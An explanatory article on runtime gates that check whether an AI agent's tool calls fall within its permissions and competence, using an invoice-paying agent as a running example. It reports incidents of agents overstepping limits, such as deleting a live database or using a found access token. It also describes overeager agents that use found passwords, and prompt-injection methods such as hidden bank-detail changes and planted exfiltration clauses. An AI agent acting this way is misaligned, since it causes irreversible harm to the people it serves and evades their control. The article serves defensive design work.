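# Runtime checks that an agent's action lies within both its competence and its granted permissions

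## What does it mean for an action to be within an agent's competence and within its permissions?

An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by operating other software. It may search a mailbox, edit a file, run a command on a server or send a payment. A runtime check is a test that a separate component applies to each such action just before it takes effect. It can test whether the action is within the agent's permissions, meaning that somebody with the right to decide has allowed it, and whether it is within the agent's competence, meaning that the agent does it well enough to be relied on. People easily confuse the two because the damage can look the same. Money sent to the wrong account is gone whether the agent wasn't allowed to send it or misread the account number. But the problems need different fixes. If an agent pays strangers, its permissions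 should be narrowed. If it pays the right suppliers the wrong amounts, it needs to read invoices more accurately, or a clerk needs to take over the ones it can't read.

### The tool call and the gate

The language model at the centre of an agent produces only text. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) describes how the host, an ordinary program that runs the model, turns that text into action. The host gives the model a description of each available tool. The model writes a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its arguments. The host executes the call and returns the result to the model, which then continues. To pay a bill, for example, an agent might call a payment tool with a supplier's name, an account number and an amount. The review defines a tool call as any request from a model that makes an outside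 system read, write, compute or transmit something, so looking up a customer's record counts as well as deleting it. The review also cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers published between November 2024 and February 2026 for one standard, the Model Context Protocol.

After the model writes a call and before the host executes it, nothing has yet happened outside the computer's memory. A gate is a component outside the model that receives each proposed action during this interval and allows it, refuses it or passes it to someone else, usually a person.

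Gates are much older than language models. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out what it would take to stop a hostile user who could write and run programs on the machine. The central proposal was a reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to reach data, a device or another program against a list of what the program's user may do. The monitor had to be tamper-proof, run on every access, and be small enough to analyse and test completely. Anderson showed how a commercial system of the day, GCOS III on a Honeywell machine, fell short. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check suspended, even when it was acting for a user. The operating system could not serve as the monitor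 either, because with its supporting software it ran to 200,000 or 300,000 instructions, far too many to verify.

Three years later, in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "complete mediation" for the requirement that every access be checked. They also listed the principle of least privilege, which says that every program and user should work with the smallest set of rights the job requires. Their main reason was that limiting rights limits the damage from an accident or error, so least privilege was from the start a partial defence against incompetence as well as abuse.

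This work implies that a gate for an agent must receive every action, be impossible for the agent to alter, and grant no more than the task needs. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a working example for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In auto mode, fixed rules let through low-risk actions such as reading files, and a second language model, the classifier, judges the rest. Many users had standing rules that allowed any shell command or any Python script. Auto mode drops those rules because they would let the potentially most damaging commands bypass the classifier. The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's prose so that the agent cannot persuade the classifier to approve a bad command. By default, the trust boundary includes only the code repository in which the user is working.

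Anderson's requirement that the mechanism be small enough to test completely is harder to meet, because nobody can test a large language model exhaustively. Any competence check that relies on a learned model has the same problem.

### Four invoices

Suppose a company uses an agent to pay its invoices. The agent's delegated scope is what the company has authorised it to do, which is to pay up to 5,000 euros per invoice to suppliers on an approved list. The company had already tested the agent on typed invoices in a single currency and found it reliable on them, so these invoices are its validated domain. The agent then receives four invoices.

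| Invoice | Within the agent's permissions? | Within its competence? |
|---|---|---|
| Typed, 1,200 euros, from a listed supplier | Yes | Yes |
| Handwritten, 1,400 euros, from a listed supplier | Yes | No |
| Typed, 7,400 euros, from a listed supplier | No | Yes |
| Handwritten, partly in dollars and partly in euros, worth about 9,000 euros, from an unlisted supplier | No | No |

An agent may have permission for an action it is not competent to perform, as the handwritten invoice for 1,400 euros shows. If the agent misreads the 1 as a 4, it will propose paying 4,400 euros. Because the supplier is listed and the amount is below the limit, a check of permissions alone would not stop the payment. A lower limit would cap the loss but would not detect the error.

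The typed invoice for 7,400 euros is the opposite case. The agent would very likely pay the right sum to the right account, but it does not have permission to spend that much. Further tests of how well it reads invoices would not change this, because only someone entitled to raise the limit can give it that permission.

In robotics, *ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), a proposal for certifying and authorising robots that work among people, makes the same distinction. It treats ability as a property of the machine and permission as a relation between the machine and its setting. (Its word for ability is "capability", which in computer security means an unforgeable reference that carries the right to use a resource.) In one example, a care-home resident asks a robot for insulin. The robot should decline, call the nursing staff and record the exchange, however well it could handle the medicine.

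Eide and Holt add that ability stays the same from place to place while authorisation varies. This is overstated, because the invoice agent is competent on one sheet of paper and incompetent on the next. Eide and Holt partly accept this in their own scheme, where evidence that a robot has gathered in a care institution does not count towards a grant for work in a private household.

### Two predicates

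The distinction becomes exact with two predicates, each true or false of a given case:

- P(a, context) is true when the action a lies within the delegated scope, given the context.
- C(x, a) is true when the agent is reliable enough at the action a on inputs like x.

In both, a stands for the whole proposed action with its arguments, so paying 1,200 euros to a supplier's account and paying 1,300 euros to the same account are different actions. The context is everything else that bears on authority. Surapani and colleagues include the chain of people and agents who passed on the authority, the scope they passed on, the time and session, and evidence of where the material behind the request came from. A payment that satisfies P on Monday can fail it on Tuesday because the company removed the supplier from its list overnight, even though the agent and the invoice are the same.

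The input x is what the agent bases the action on, here the invoice. "Reliable enough" refers to how often the agent goes wrong over many such inputs, not to any single outcome. An agent that happens to read one handwritten invoice correctly has still acted outside its competence, and it can occasionally misread a typed invoice while acting within its competence.

C depends on the action as well as the document. Suppose a scanned invoice arrives blurred. The agent needs the supplier's name and the month to file it, but every digit of the amount and the account number to pay it. The blur may leave the name legible and the digits doubtful, so the agent may be able to file the invoice correctly but not pay it.

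Whether an agent is competent to act also depends on how much an error would cost. Let e be the probability that the agent gets the action wrong on this input, L the cost of a wrong action and r the cost of handing the case to a clerk. Letting the agent act is cheaper when e × L is less than r, or equivalently when e is less than r/L. In an invented but plausible example, a clerk's time costs 3 euros per case, finding a misfiled invoice costs 10 euros and recovering a wrong payment costs 500 euros. Letting the agent file is then cheaper if its error rate is below 30 per cent, but letting it pay is cheaper only if its error rate is below 0.6 per cent. An agent that gets 5 per cent of blurred invoices wrong at either task is therefore competent to file them but not to pay them. A single competence score for each document would miss this difference because it ignores what the agent proposes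 to do with the document.

P and C also become true in different ways. The company can make P true immediately by deciding to, even for an agent it has never tested. Making C true takes a better model or a clearer scan rather than a decision, and tests only show how competent the agent already is.

A gate that tests for both properties allows an action only when P(a, context) and C(x, a) both hold, and in practice it has to estimate both. C must be estimated because no one knows the exact error rate on a given scan. P is easy to check when the grant consists of a list and a number, but much delegation happens in ordinary language, so P often has to be estimated too. In one case from Anthropic's incident log, a user asked the agent to "clean up old branches" (lines of development in a code project), and the agent started deleting branches on the shared server. Whether P held depends on whether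 the user meant those branches or only the copies on the local machine.

### Four causes of dangerous actions

Anthropic lists four reasons an agent might take a dangerous action: overeager help, honest mistakes, prompt injection and a misaligned model. These reasons do not correspond neatly to the two conditions of competence and permission.

Overeager help violates P. The agent understands the user's goal but goes further to achieve it than the user would approve, for example by using a password it found along the way. It may still act skilfully, as when an invoice agent flawlessly adds a missing supplier to the approved list so that it can finish the day's payments. Such actions are hard to spot because they resemble good problem-solving, and Anthropic's classifier let through 17 per cent of the 52 real examples in its test set.

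An overeager action can also be incompetent. In April 2026, an agent in the programming tool Cursor met a credential mismatch at PocketOS, a software company that serves car rental firms. TechRadar's *'It took 9 seconds'* reports that the agent searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live data. Nobody had asked for the deletion, and it would not fix a credential mismatch, so the action failed both P (permission) and C (competence). The disruption lasted 30 hours, according to *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), and the company has since recovered the data.

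In an honest mistake, the agent misjudges what its action will affect, for example by treating a shared resource as a test resource or a colleague's branch as its own. C fails here, and P may fail too, since the colleague's branch is outside the delegated scope even if the agent believes otherwise. On the handwritten invoice, a reading of 4,400 euros violates only C, while a reading of 7,400 violates both. A permission check therefore catches only the misreadings that fall outside the mandate.

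A permission check can catch more if it applies the mandate strictly. Another user in Anthropic's log said "cancel my job", and the agent searched the jobs on a computing cluster, picked the one with the most similar name and tried to delete it. The agent's mistake was a poor guess, but the classifier is meant to block the action as unauthorised, because its rule treats anything the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. A strict permission check can therefore catch some failures of competence, though it also blocks good guesses. The rule doesn't help where the mandate deliberately leaves the choice to the agent, as the invoice mandate does for every amount up to 5,000 euros.

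In a prompt injection attack, someone plants instructions in material that an agent reads, to divert it from its user's task. For example, an invoice might say, in white type on white paper, that the supplier's bank details have changed. If the company's list ties each supplier to an account number, the resulting payment violates P. A dishonest supplier who is already on the list could instead submit a typed invoice for 4,900 euros, all in one currency, with a hidden note that no purchase order is needed. The sum is below the limit and the company has tested that format, so neither predicate fails under the mandate as written, and the company pays for goods that nobody ordered.

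Surapani and colleagues would still count this as a failure of authorisation. In their analysis, the agent treats the planted text as if it had the user's authority, and a gate should test whether the content that prompted an action had the authority to do so. The context in P would therefore have to include the source of each instruction, which a list of suppliers and a spending limit do not provide. One could reasonably say instead that C fails, because the company's tests contained no invoices with hidden instructions, but a competence check based only on typeface and currency would not distinguish such invoices from the ones tested.

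A misaligned model, in Anthropic's sense, pursues a goal of its own. When its classifier ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic wrote that it did not see this in practice, though it evaluates every model for it before release. Such an agent can cause harm while staying within both its competence and its permissions. If it favoured one supplier, it could pay that supplier's invoices on arrival and leave other suppliers' invoices until the last permitted day. Every payment would be accurate and within the mandate. The harm would lie in the pattern, which a gate that judges one action at a time cannot detect unless its context includes a history of past actions. Anthropic holds that the defence in all four cases is to block the action, but this works only when something about the single action reveals the problem.

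### A database deleted with valid credentials

In February 2026, the engineer Alexey Grigorev lost the production database of an online course platform when an agent with valid credentials destroyed it. Grigorev described the incident in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published under the name alexeyondata, and Nolan (2026) reported it for Fortune in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*.

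Grigorev was using Claude Code to run Terraform, a tool that creates and deletes cloud servers and databases from a written description. Terraform records everything it manages in a state file. That file was still on an old computer, so Terraform had no record of the existing platform and began to build a second one. Grigorev stopped it and told the agent to identify the new duplicates and delete only those. While the agent was doing so, Grigorev copied the old state file to the new machine, and the agent replaced the current one with it. The agent then said it would finish by running "terraform destroy", which it described as cleaner and simpler. Because the state file now described the live platform, the command deleted the platform's database, network, load balancers and automatic backups. This erased two and a half years of student submissions, which Amazon's cloud division restored about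 24 hours later from a snapshot that Grigorev could not see.

The credentials allowed the agent to delete the whole platform, but the instruction covered only the duplicates. A permission check that consulted only the credentials would have allowed the command. A check that compared the command with the instruction would have had to establish what the state file contained, which the agent had got wrong. The case also shows how much C depends on the input, since the same command would have been a sound way to finish the job if the state file had listed only the duplicates. A request for approval might not have saved the database either, because Grigorev saw the agent's announcement, found it logical and let the command run. Grigorev has since reviewed every Terraform plan by hand and run the commands without the agent.

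Outsiders often cannot tell which of the two properties an action lacked. Nolan also relays a Financial Times report that an outage at Amazon's cloud division in December 2025 followed changes that engineers had allowed Kiro, the company's own coding agent, to make. Amazon replied that the cause was a misconfigured role that gave too much access, and that any tool or manual action could have had the same result. It said the outage affected one service in one of 39 regions. The two accounts are compatible as far as they go, since a role that grants too much access can let a wrong command cause an outage. Amazon added safeguards including mandatory peer review for production access, which gives a second person the chance to stop both unauthorised and mistaken changes.

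## What does capability-based security guarantee, and where does it fail?

Most operating systems record permissions in access-control lists. Each file has a list of the users who may read or change it, and the system checks the list when a program requests the file by name. A capability instead combines the name and the permission in one unforgeable reference to a resource. A program that holds this reference can use the resource in the ways the capability allows, and a program without it cannot even request access. Several recent designs for AI agents use capabilities because access-control lists have a weakness that closely resembles prompt injection.

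### Names and rights

Capability-based security dates from the 1960s, when computers began to run programs for many people at once. In an early design, the operating system kept a numbered list of capabilities for each computation. Each entry pointed to an object, such as a segment of memory, and recorded what the computation could do with it, such as read it but not write to it. A program used an object by giving its entry number, so it could not refer to anything outside its list. One purpose was to contain mistakes, since a programmer could give an untested program its own short list so that its bugs could not damage the programmer's other files.

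*Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) rejects many computer scientists' view that capabilities and access-control lists are equivalent. In a table with users as rows and files as columns, an access-control list is a column and a list of capabilities is a row, but the table leaves out how programs refer to things and how rights are transferred. With access-control lists, a program refers to a file by a name that anyone can type, and the right to open it comes from somewhere else, usually the user account the program runs under. The paper calls authority "ambient" when a program exercises it without selecting it.

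Access-control lists need a name for each user, so administrators keep the set of users small and stable. In practice, every program a user starts then has all of that user's rights. A capability system can give each running program its own set of rights, as the principle of least privilege requires. An agent that works through its user's logged-in accounts has ambient authority over everything in them.

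### The compiler that overwrote the billing file

The standard example of what ambient authority can do comes from Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988). About eleven years earlier, Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers, kept a compiler in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The compiler also recorded usage statistics in a file in SYSX, so the staff gave it a licence to write to any file in that directory, which also held the company's billing records. A user who had learned the billing file's name entered it as the destination for debugging output. When the compiler tried to open the file, the operating system allowed it because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

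The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when its programmers wrote it, and became wrong only when someone added the licence. Hardy considers several repairs. The compiler could refuse every file name in SYSX, but some users had legitimate reasons to use files there. It could refuse the name of the billing file, but then someone would have to change the compiler whenever another sensitive file appeared. Tymshare added a system call that let the compiler choose between its own authority and the user's, but some programs soon needed more than two authorities. When Hardy last wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "and"s and "or"s.

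According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler had authority from two sources and no way to keep them apart. Such a program is called a confused deputy because someone can get it to use one party's authority for another party's purpose.

To remove the fault with capabilities, the staff give the compiler a capability for the statistics file and nothing else in SYSX. A user who wants debugging output must pass the compiler a capability for the output file, not a name. Someone with no right to the billing file has no capability for it to pass. The compiler writes the debugging output with the user's capability and the statistics with its own. A user who has a right to some file in SYSX can still send output there, which a ban on names would have prevented. The compiler's programmer can still mix up the two capabilities. Miller and colleagues also warn that a program remains open to confusion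 if it tries every key it holds until one works.

An agent that reads a stranger's invoice and pays with the company's credentials is in the compiler's position. The invoice supplies the account number and the company supplies the right to pay. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, audited the public code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain with LangGraph, LlamaIndex and the Stripe Agent Toolkit. By default, all three let a developer choose which tools an agent can see, but none checks the values in a particular call against a policy before running it. In a test with a simulated payment system, LangChain ran a call that redirected a merchant's payouts to an attacker's account. (The "capability gates" of the title are choices about which tools to show, not capabilities in Hardy's sense.)

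The deletion of Alexey Grigorev's course platform followed the same pattern, although no attacker was involved. A state file determined what "terraform destroy" would delete, and separate credentials authorized the deletion. Under a strict capability design, the agent would have received a capability for each duplicate server when it created that server. Naming the live platform in a file would not have allowed the agent to delete it.

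### Attenuation, revocation and confinement

Attenuation means passing on a weaker right than one holds. Suppose the finance director of the invoice company holds a capability to pay any sum from the company's account. The director creates a program that accepts payment requests, rejects any above 5,000 euros or to an unlisted supplier, and forwards the rest to the account. The agent receives a capability for this program only. To have a helper pay one invoice, the agent can create a similar wrapper around its own capability, with a lower limit, and give the helper access to that, without anyone editing a central list. Because each wrapper can only forward requests to the one above it, no helper can pay more than 5,000 euros on an invoice, however long the chain is.

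An old objection is that nobody can revoke a capability. This is literally true, since not even the creator of a resource can remove a capability from a program that holds it. Miller and colleagues answer that the grantor can hand out access through an intermediary and then disable the intermediary:

1. The director creates two linked objects, F and R. F passes every request it receives to R, and R passes it to the account.
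2. The director gives F to the agent and keeps R. The agent can use F as if it were the account.
3. To end the access, the director tells R to stop forwarding, and R discards its reference to the account.

After revocation, the agent still holds the forwarder F, but F no longer gives it access to anything. If the agent had passed its access to a helper, the helper also received only F and loses access at the same moment. Redell described this method in 1974. Revocation does not undo payments the agent has already made.

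Most capability systems can confine capabilities, despite the objection that any program holding one can copy it to others. In these systems, a program can send messages only to objects for which it holds a capability, and it can pass on capabilities only in such messages. To pass its payment right to an outside program, the agent would also need a capability for that program. If no chain of capabilities leads out of a group of programs, no right can leave the group.

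Boebert constructed an apparent counterexample in 1984. Two programs, one cleared for secrets and one not, can both read a public segment of memory. The uncleared program has a capability to write to that segment and stores a copy of the capability there. The cleared program picks up the copy and uses it to write secrets into the public segment. Miller and colleagues reply that the attack works only if programs can store capabilities wherever they can store data. Nearly all capability systems control storing capabilities and storing data separately, and a formal proof shows that any system that does so can enforce confinement.

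Miller and Shapiro, in *Paradigm Regained*, trace the supposed impossibility proofs to the assumption that the only way to control access is to change who holds which capabilities. Revocation through the intermediary R instead changes how R behaves, and the agent still holds F afterward.

In a mailing-list reply that shares its title with the paper *Capability Myths Demolished*, Gutmann (2015) objected that one can demolish all sorts of myths with carefully picked examples and solutions that need not work in practice. This is a fair warning against assuming that capabilities are practical everywhere. But one working system is enough to refute the claim that capability systems cannot confine programs, and Karger, who had made that claim, acknowledged that the KeyKOS operating system did so. Hardy's report that capability systems turned out smaller than their rivals is weaker evidence, because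 Hardy was senior architect at the company that built KeyKOS.

Boebert's attack is still relevant to agents because some agent systems represent a capability as a string of characters, which programs can copy. For example, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao's AgentCap (*AGENTCAP*, 2026) issues a signed token for each tool call. The token names one agent and one session, and a gateway in front of the tools rejects it if any other agent presents it. In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money expires after 30 seconds and covers a single payment.

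### CaMeL: keeping the plan away from the data

Hardy's remedy requires the compiler to distinguish references supplied by the user from those supplied by the staff. A language model receives the user's request and the text of an invoice as one stream of words, with no such separation by source. CaMeL, a 2025 defence against prompt injection, restores the separation by using two models. As *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes the design, a privileged model works from the user's request, never reads untrusted data directly, and writes a program for the task. A quarantined model reads the untrusted data and returns values, but cannot call tools. As the program runs, CaMeL labels each value with its source and checks the labels before a sensitive tool receives the value.

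Suppose a user asks such an agent to pay this month's invoice from a supplier. The privileged model writes a program that fetches the invoice, has the quarantined model extract the amount and account number, and makes the payment. Hidden text in the invoice cannot add a step, because the privileged model wrote the program before either model read the invoice. The text can still corrupt a value, for example by getting the quarantined model to return an attacker's account number. The label then shows that the number came from the invoice, so a policy that accepts account numbers only from the company's supplier list blocks the payment.

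*guardscope* (2026), a study of which actions runtime controls check, classifies CaMeL as a capability-based system because CaMeL extracts capabilities from the user's request. But CaMeL's labels restrict where a piece of data may go, whereas the capability Hardy's compiler needed was a right to use a file.

Garby and colleagues identify two gaps in CaMeL's labelling. The first occurs when a program changes a variable only if a secret condition holds. CaMeL raises the variable's label only if the change happens. Otherwise, the variable still counts as public, even though its unchanged value reveals the secret. The second gap occurs because CaMeL does not track labels in the loop that reruns a program after the policy blocks it. Whether the policy blocked a run can reveal one bit of a secret, and an attacker who can repeat the run can extract the rest.

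A strict policy can block legitimate tasks as well as attacks, because both may send outside data to sensitive tools, as when an agent takes the amount of a payment from a bill. AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection, contains 97 tasks in banking, travel, workplace chat (Slack) and office work, along with attacks hidden in the material the agent reads. In *Language-Based Agent Control*, Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026) ran CaMeL with four recent models on the 21 Slack tasks. Depending on the model, CaMeL completed 4 to 6 tasks with its policy checks on and 13 to 17 with them off. Garby and colleagues report that the checks halve CaMeL's success on the banking tasks.

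The loss is avoidable. Garby and colleagues wrote an agent in a small programming language and gave machine-checked proofs that its labelling rules are sound. With its checks always on, the agent completed about as many banking tasks as CaMeL did with its checks off, and attacks succeeded in only two of 1,296 attacked runs.

### Putting the permission check in the programming language

Zhou and colleagues built Elba, a system in which the agent writes each step as a short Haskell program. The program's type shows which effects it can have on the outside world. Before the program runs, a type checker rejects it if those effects exceed what the developer has allowed.

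File access in Elba closely follows Hardy's remedy. The agent receives a value of type Path, which stands for one directory and carries the right to use it. The agent can narrow the Path to a single file, but it cannot make a Path from a name written as text. A program that asks for the system's password file by name therefore fails the type check. A run-time check catches links that lead out of the directory. An agent can start sub-agents with no more rights than its own.

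With policies on, Elba completed 8 to 10 of the 21 Slack tasks, about twice as many as CaMeL. All four models resisted all the benchmark's standard attacks on both systems even with policies off, so Zhou and colleagues could not use these attacks to test whether the policies added any security. They therefore simulated the worst case by altering Elba so that a sub-agent that read a planted instruction received it as its whole task. Over 735 such runs per model, the policies stopped every attack, whereas up to 42 per cent succeeded without them. The policies also reduced the number of tasks the agents completed under attack by between a third and 44 per cent.

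AgentCap is less strict. Policy authors mark particular arguments as sensitive, such as the payee, and AgentCap rejects a value for them if it comes only from untrusted content. Across all of AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 33 per cent of runs against an unprotected agent using GPT-5.4 with its reasoning switched off, and in none with AgentCap. When there was no attack, the share of tasks completed fell by 7 percentage points with AgentCap. This is a much smaller drop than with CaMeL or Elba, but the tests covered different tasks, and AgentCap has not yet been tested against attackers who adapt to it.

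### DelegateGuard: capabilities passed between agents

Agents increasingly hand parts of a task to other agents and pass on authority with the work. *DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that summarises a confidential contract and leaves the formatting to a second agent. An attacker has planted a clause in the contract with an instruction to send the contract's restrictive covenants to an outside web address. In the paper's threat model, an attacker can plant such instructions in tool output, shared memory or messages between agents, and an agent that reads them may propose any action. The attacker cannot forge capabilities, tamper with the gate or bypass it.

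Each DelegateGuard capability refers to a grant, and the gate allows an action only if all of the following hold:

- the agent proposing the action is the holder of the capability;
- the purpose of the action falls within the purpose of the grant;
- the grant includes the operation, such as reading or sending;
- the grant includes every label on the data, such as "confidential contract";
- the grant includes the destination;
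- nobody has revoked this capability or any capability above it in the chain.

An agent can create a grant for another agent only if the new grant's purpose, operations, labels and destinations all fall within those of its own grant, and the new grant allows fewer further handovers. The user's original grant is therefore an authority ceiling, the most that any agent in the chain may do. In the example, the formatting agent may transform the text and send it to the user, but the gate blocks it from sending anything to the outside address because that address is not among the destinations in its grant.

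Tran-Truong and colleagues built 45 attacks from five office workflows, each with a harmless counterpart. The gate blocked all the attacks and none of the harmless counterparts. They note that this only confirms that the program follows its specification, because every attack involved a request outside the grant. Two small open models that read the planted instructions proposed the attacker's action in 42 and 44 of the 45 cases, and the gate blocked every such action. In longer conversations between agents, unguarded workflows leaked data in 38 of 45 attacks and guarded ones in 9.

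They then wrote 26 attacks, most of which stay within the granted authority, and compared DelegateGuard with other defences. They also tested each defence on five attempts to act after the user had cancelled the task and on five attempts to send the wrong data to a permitted destination.

| Defence | Leaks in 26 attacks | False blocks in 5 harmless tasks | Misses after cancellation, of 5 | Misses with wrong data, of 5 |
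|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| List of permitted destinations | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Labels on data | 3 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Monitor that searches for the secret | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| DelegateGuard | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the 26 attacks, DelegateGuard leaked exactly as often as a plain list of destinations. Its advantage is in the last two columns, where the gate has to check whose authority an agent is using, for which data, and whether that authority is still valid. The test is small and comes from DelegateGuard's own designers, but the result follows from the design, because a list of destinations doesn't change when a user cancels a task.

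### Broad grants, shells and leftover rights

A capability system enforces whatever grant it receives, including a careless one. When Tran-Truong and colleagues added one outside web address to the grants, as a developer might for convenience, 30 of the 45 attacks succeeded. The gate still blocked the other 15 because they relied on revoked rights. Several other mistakes did no harm or only made the gate too strict. Leaving out the right to send data, for instance, blocked all the harmless tasks but let no attack through.

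AgentCap has the same weakness. With GPT-4o, an older model, about 5 per cent of the AgentDojo attacks still succeeded. Some only required the agent to write a misleading reply, which no tool gate would detect. Others used an argument that the policy authors had not marked as sensitive, or a field that they had not labelled as untrusted. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao call the last two kinds policy gaps rather than enforcement failures. The gate missed the attack in both cases, though the distinction helps whoever has to repair the system.

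Some tools are so general that any grant for them is broad. A shell runs whatever commands it receives, so a capability for an unrestricted shell covers every file, program and network connection the shell can reach. Filtering the commands helps little. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a filter that can parse only shell commands and so cannot interpret a one-line Python command that opens a forbidden file. *guardscope* cites a similar finding from ActPlane, which enforces policies inside the operating system, that a gate intercepting only tool calls misses actions a program takes indirectly. Elba avoids the problem by giving the agent no shell, but a developer must then supply a typed function for each outside program the agent needs.

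Permissions can also outlast the task. An agent may wait in a queue while its user cancels the job, then carry out its part with a permission that still works. To prevent this, DelegateGuard checks the whole chain of grants at every action, which works only if someone has revoked the grant. AgentCap instead makes tokens expire quickly. A long-lived grant may even outlast the model it was meant for, if the operator replaces the model without changing the permissions.

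### Leaks through a permitted channel

All nine of DelegateGuard's leaks in the longer conversations, and all three in the 26 attacks, happened in the same workflow, in which an agent reviews code that contains an undisclosed security flaw and posts a comment in a repository that outsiders can read. The gate allows the comment because posting it is the agent's job, so a hijacked agent can include the details of the flaw.

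Tran-Truong and colleagues prove that no gate of this kind can prevent such leaks. Their Proposition 1 covers any gate that decides from the holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and chain of grants, and ignores the message's content and length. For every destination that an active grant permits and an outsider can observe, the gate lets arbitrary secret content through to that destination in at least one run.

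Suppose the gate allows a harmless message to a destination that an outsider can read. If the message's text is replaced with a secret while the holder, purpose, labels, operation, destination and chain of grants stay the same, the gate will allow the new message too, because it bases its decision only on those properties. The outsider can then read the secret.

The proposition covers "arbitrary" data only if the labels stay the same. In the 26 attacks, the agent declared the labels on what it sent, so a hijacked agent could leave one out. If a trusted component attached the labels and tracked them through every rewrite, the gate could refuse any secret whose label the grant excluded. The proposition would then cover only data that the grant allows at that destination. The code review would still leak, because the agent is allowed to use the flaw's details in its comment.

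The same problem appeared in three other workflows with publicly visible destinations, where 36 of 84 attacks leaked data. None did when the researchers treated every destination as private. They recommend also checking the content sent to visible destinations. Checking content everywhere would disrupt legitimate work, since the monitor in their comparison blocked four of the five harmless tasks.

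### A valid payment of the wrong amount

Capabilities also don't guarantee that their holder will use them well. Suppose the invoice company adopts every protection described above. Its agent holds a capability that covers one payment of up to 5,000 euros to a listed supplier and expires after 30 seconds. The account number comes from the company's own records, and the director can revoke the capability at any time. If the agent misreads the handwritten invoice for 1,400 euros as 4,400, the gate still allows the payment.

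The reasoning behind Proposition 1 applies here too. The gate's decision depends on the payee, the limit and the validity of the grant. These are the same for the correct payment and the incorrect one, so a gate that allows the correct payment must also allow the incorrect one. CaMeL's labels would not help, because the amount has to come from the invoice, and the label records where a number came from but not whether the model read it correctly.

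The company could issue a capability for exactly 1,400 euros, and the gate would stop the misread payment, but someone would have to know the right amount before the agent acted. If the company has a purchase order for the same sum, it can take the limit from there. But if the invoice is the only record, whoever sets the limit must first read the handwriting, which is the job the company wanted the agent to do.

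Good design can still prevent some errors. Zhou and colleagues had two agents compile bibliographies on computer science topics. An ordinary agent, which wrote out the references itself, got the authors, year or identifier wrong in 19 of 1,002 references. An Elba agent made no such errors in 925 references, because it could include only entries taken unaltered from a trusted database. But the type checker would have accepted a correctly copied entry for a paper on the wrong topic.

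## How do rule-based tool permissions work, and where do they fail?

Under rule-based permissions, an agent keeps its ordinary tools, and a program called a rule engine checks each tool call against a list of rules before the call runs. A company can read the list and change a single rule without rebuilding the agent. But the engine can apply only the rules someone has written, and only to the information available to it.

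### Two payments and four rules

A rule engine handles a call in four steps:

1. It intercepts the call, as any gate does.
2. It reads the tool's name and arguments.
3. It goes through the rules for that tool in order and stops at the first one whose condition the arguments meet.
4. It returns that rule's decision. "Allow" lets the call run, "deny" blocks it, and "ask" holds it until a person decides. If no rule matches, the engine applies a default.

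The invoice company could write its mandate like this:

| Order | Decision | Tool | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Deny | Pay | The supplier is not on the approved list, or the account number differs from the one on the list |
| 2 | Ask the finance director | Pay | The amount is above 5,000 euros |
| 3 | Allow | Pay | The amount is 5,000 euros or less |
| 4 | Allow | Read an invoice | Always |
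| Default | Deny | Any tool | No rule matches |

Suppose the agent proposes to pay 7,400 euros to a listed supplier's usual account. Rule 1 does not match but rule 2 does, so the engine refers the payment to the finance director.

Next, the agent reads a 1,200-euro invoice with a hidden note that the supplier's bank details have changed, and it proposes to pay the new account. This call matches both rule 1 and rule 3. The engine checks rule 1 first and blocks the payment, but if the two rules were in the opposite order, it would have paid the attacker. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) prevents this mistake by sorting every deny rule ahead of every allow rule. A deny rule can also have the system consult the user, end the run, or return an error message that explains the refusal so that the agent can try something else.

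### AgentSpec: trigger, check and enforcement

*AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) introduces a small language for writing such rules. Each rule has three parts. The trigger is an event, such as a proposed bank transfer or a change in the agent's surroundings. The check is a set of yes-or-no conditions that must all hold. The enforcement is the engine's response, which can be to stop the agent, ask the user, carry out a substitute action or have the language model reconsider.

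In AgentSpec's example, a user asks an agent to send $100 to their son Bob. The rule's trigger is a transfer, its check is whether the recipient is someone other than a verified family member, and its enforcement is to ask the user. The payment to the son goes through, but a payment to a new colleague also called Bob would wait for confirmation. AgentSpec allows any action that triggers no rule, which is the opposite of the invoice company's default.

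Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on three kinds of agent, including a programming agent that they gave 750 risky instructions from the RedCode-Exec benchmark. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 of those programs. The rules flagged none of the 58 programs in two of the 25 risk categories, because the agent had not written the flaw that the instructions asked for. They flagged 91 per cent of the programs in the other 23 categories. The researchers inspected the flagged programs and judged about one in six harmless.

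The second agent did household tasks with a robot arm. Without rules, it completed 79 per cent of the tasks in the worst of ten hazard categories, and with rules it completed no hazardous tasks. One rule, which let the agent pour liquid only onto listed objects that may get wet, accounted for 96 of the 250 hazardous scenarios. Success on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent with the rules. For a self-driving system, the rules prevented traffic violations in all eight scenarios. Checking the rules' conditions took one to three milliseconds in the first two settings, compared with 25 seconds for the programming agent's average run.

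The researchers wrote the rules from descriptions of the same risks they tested. The results therefore show only that rules work well against risks someone has already listed.

### Progent: permissions that can shrink freely

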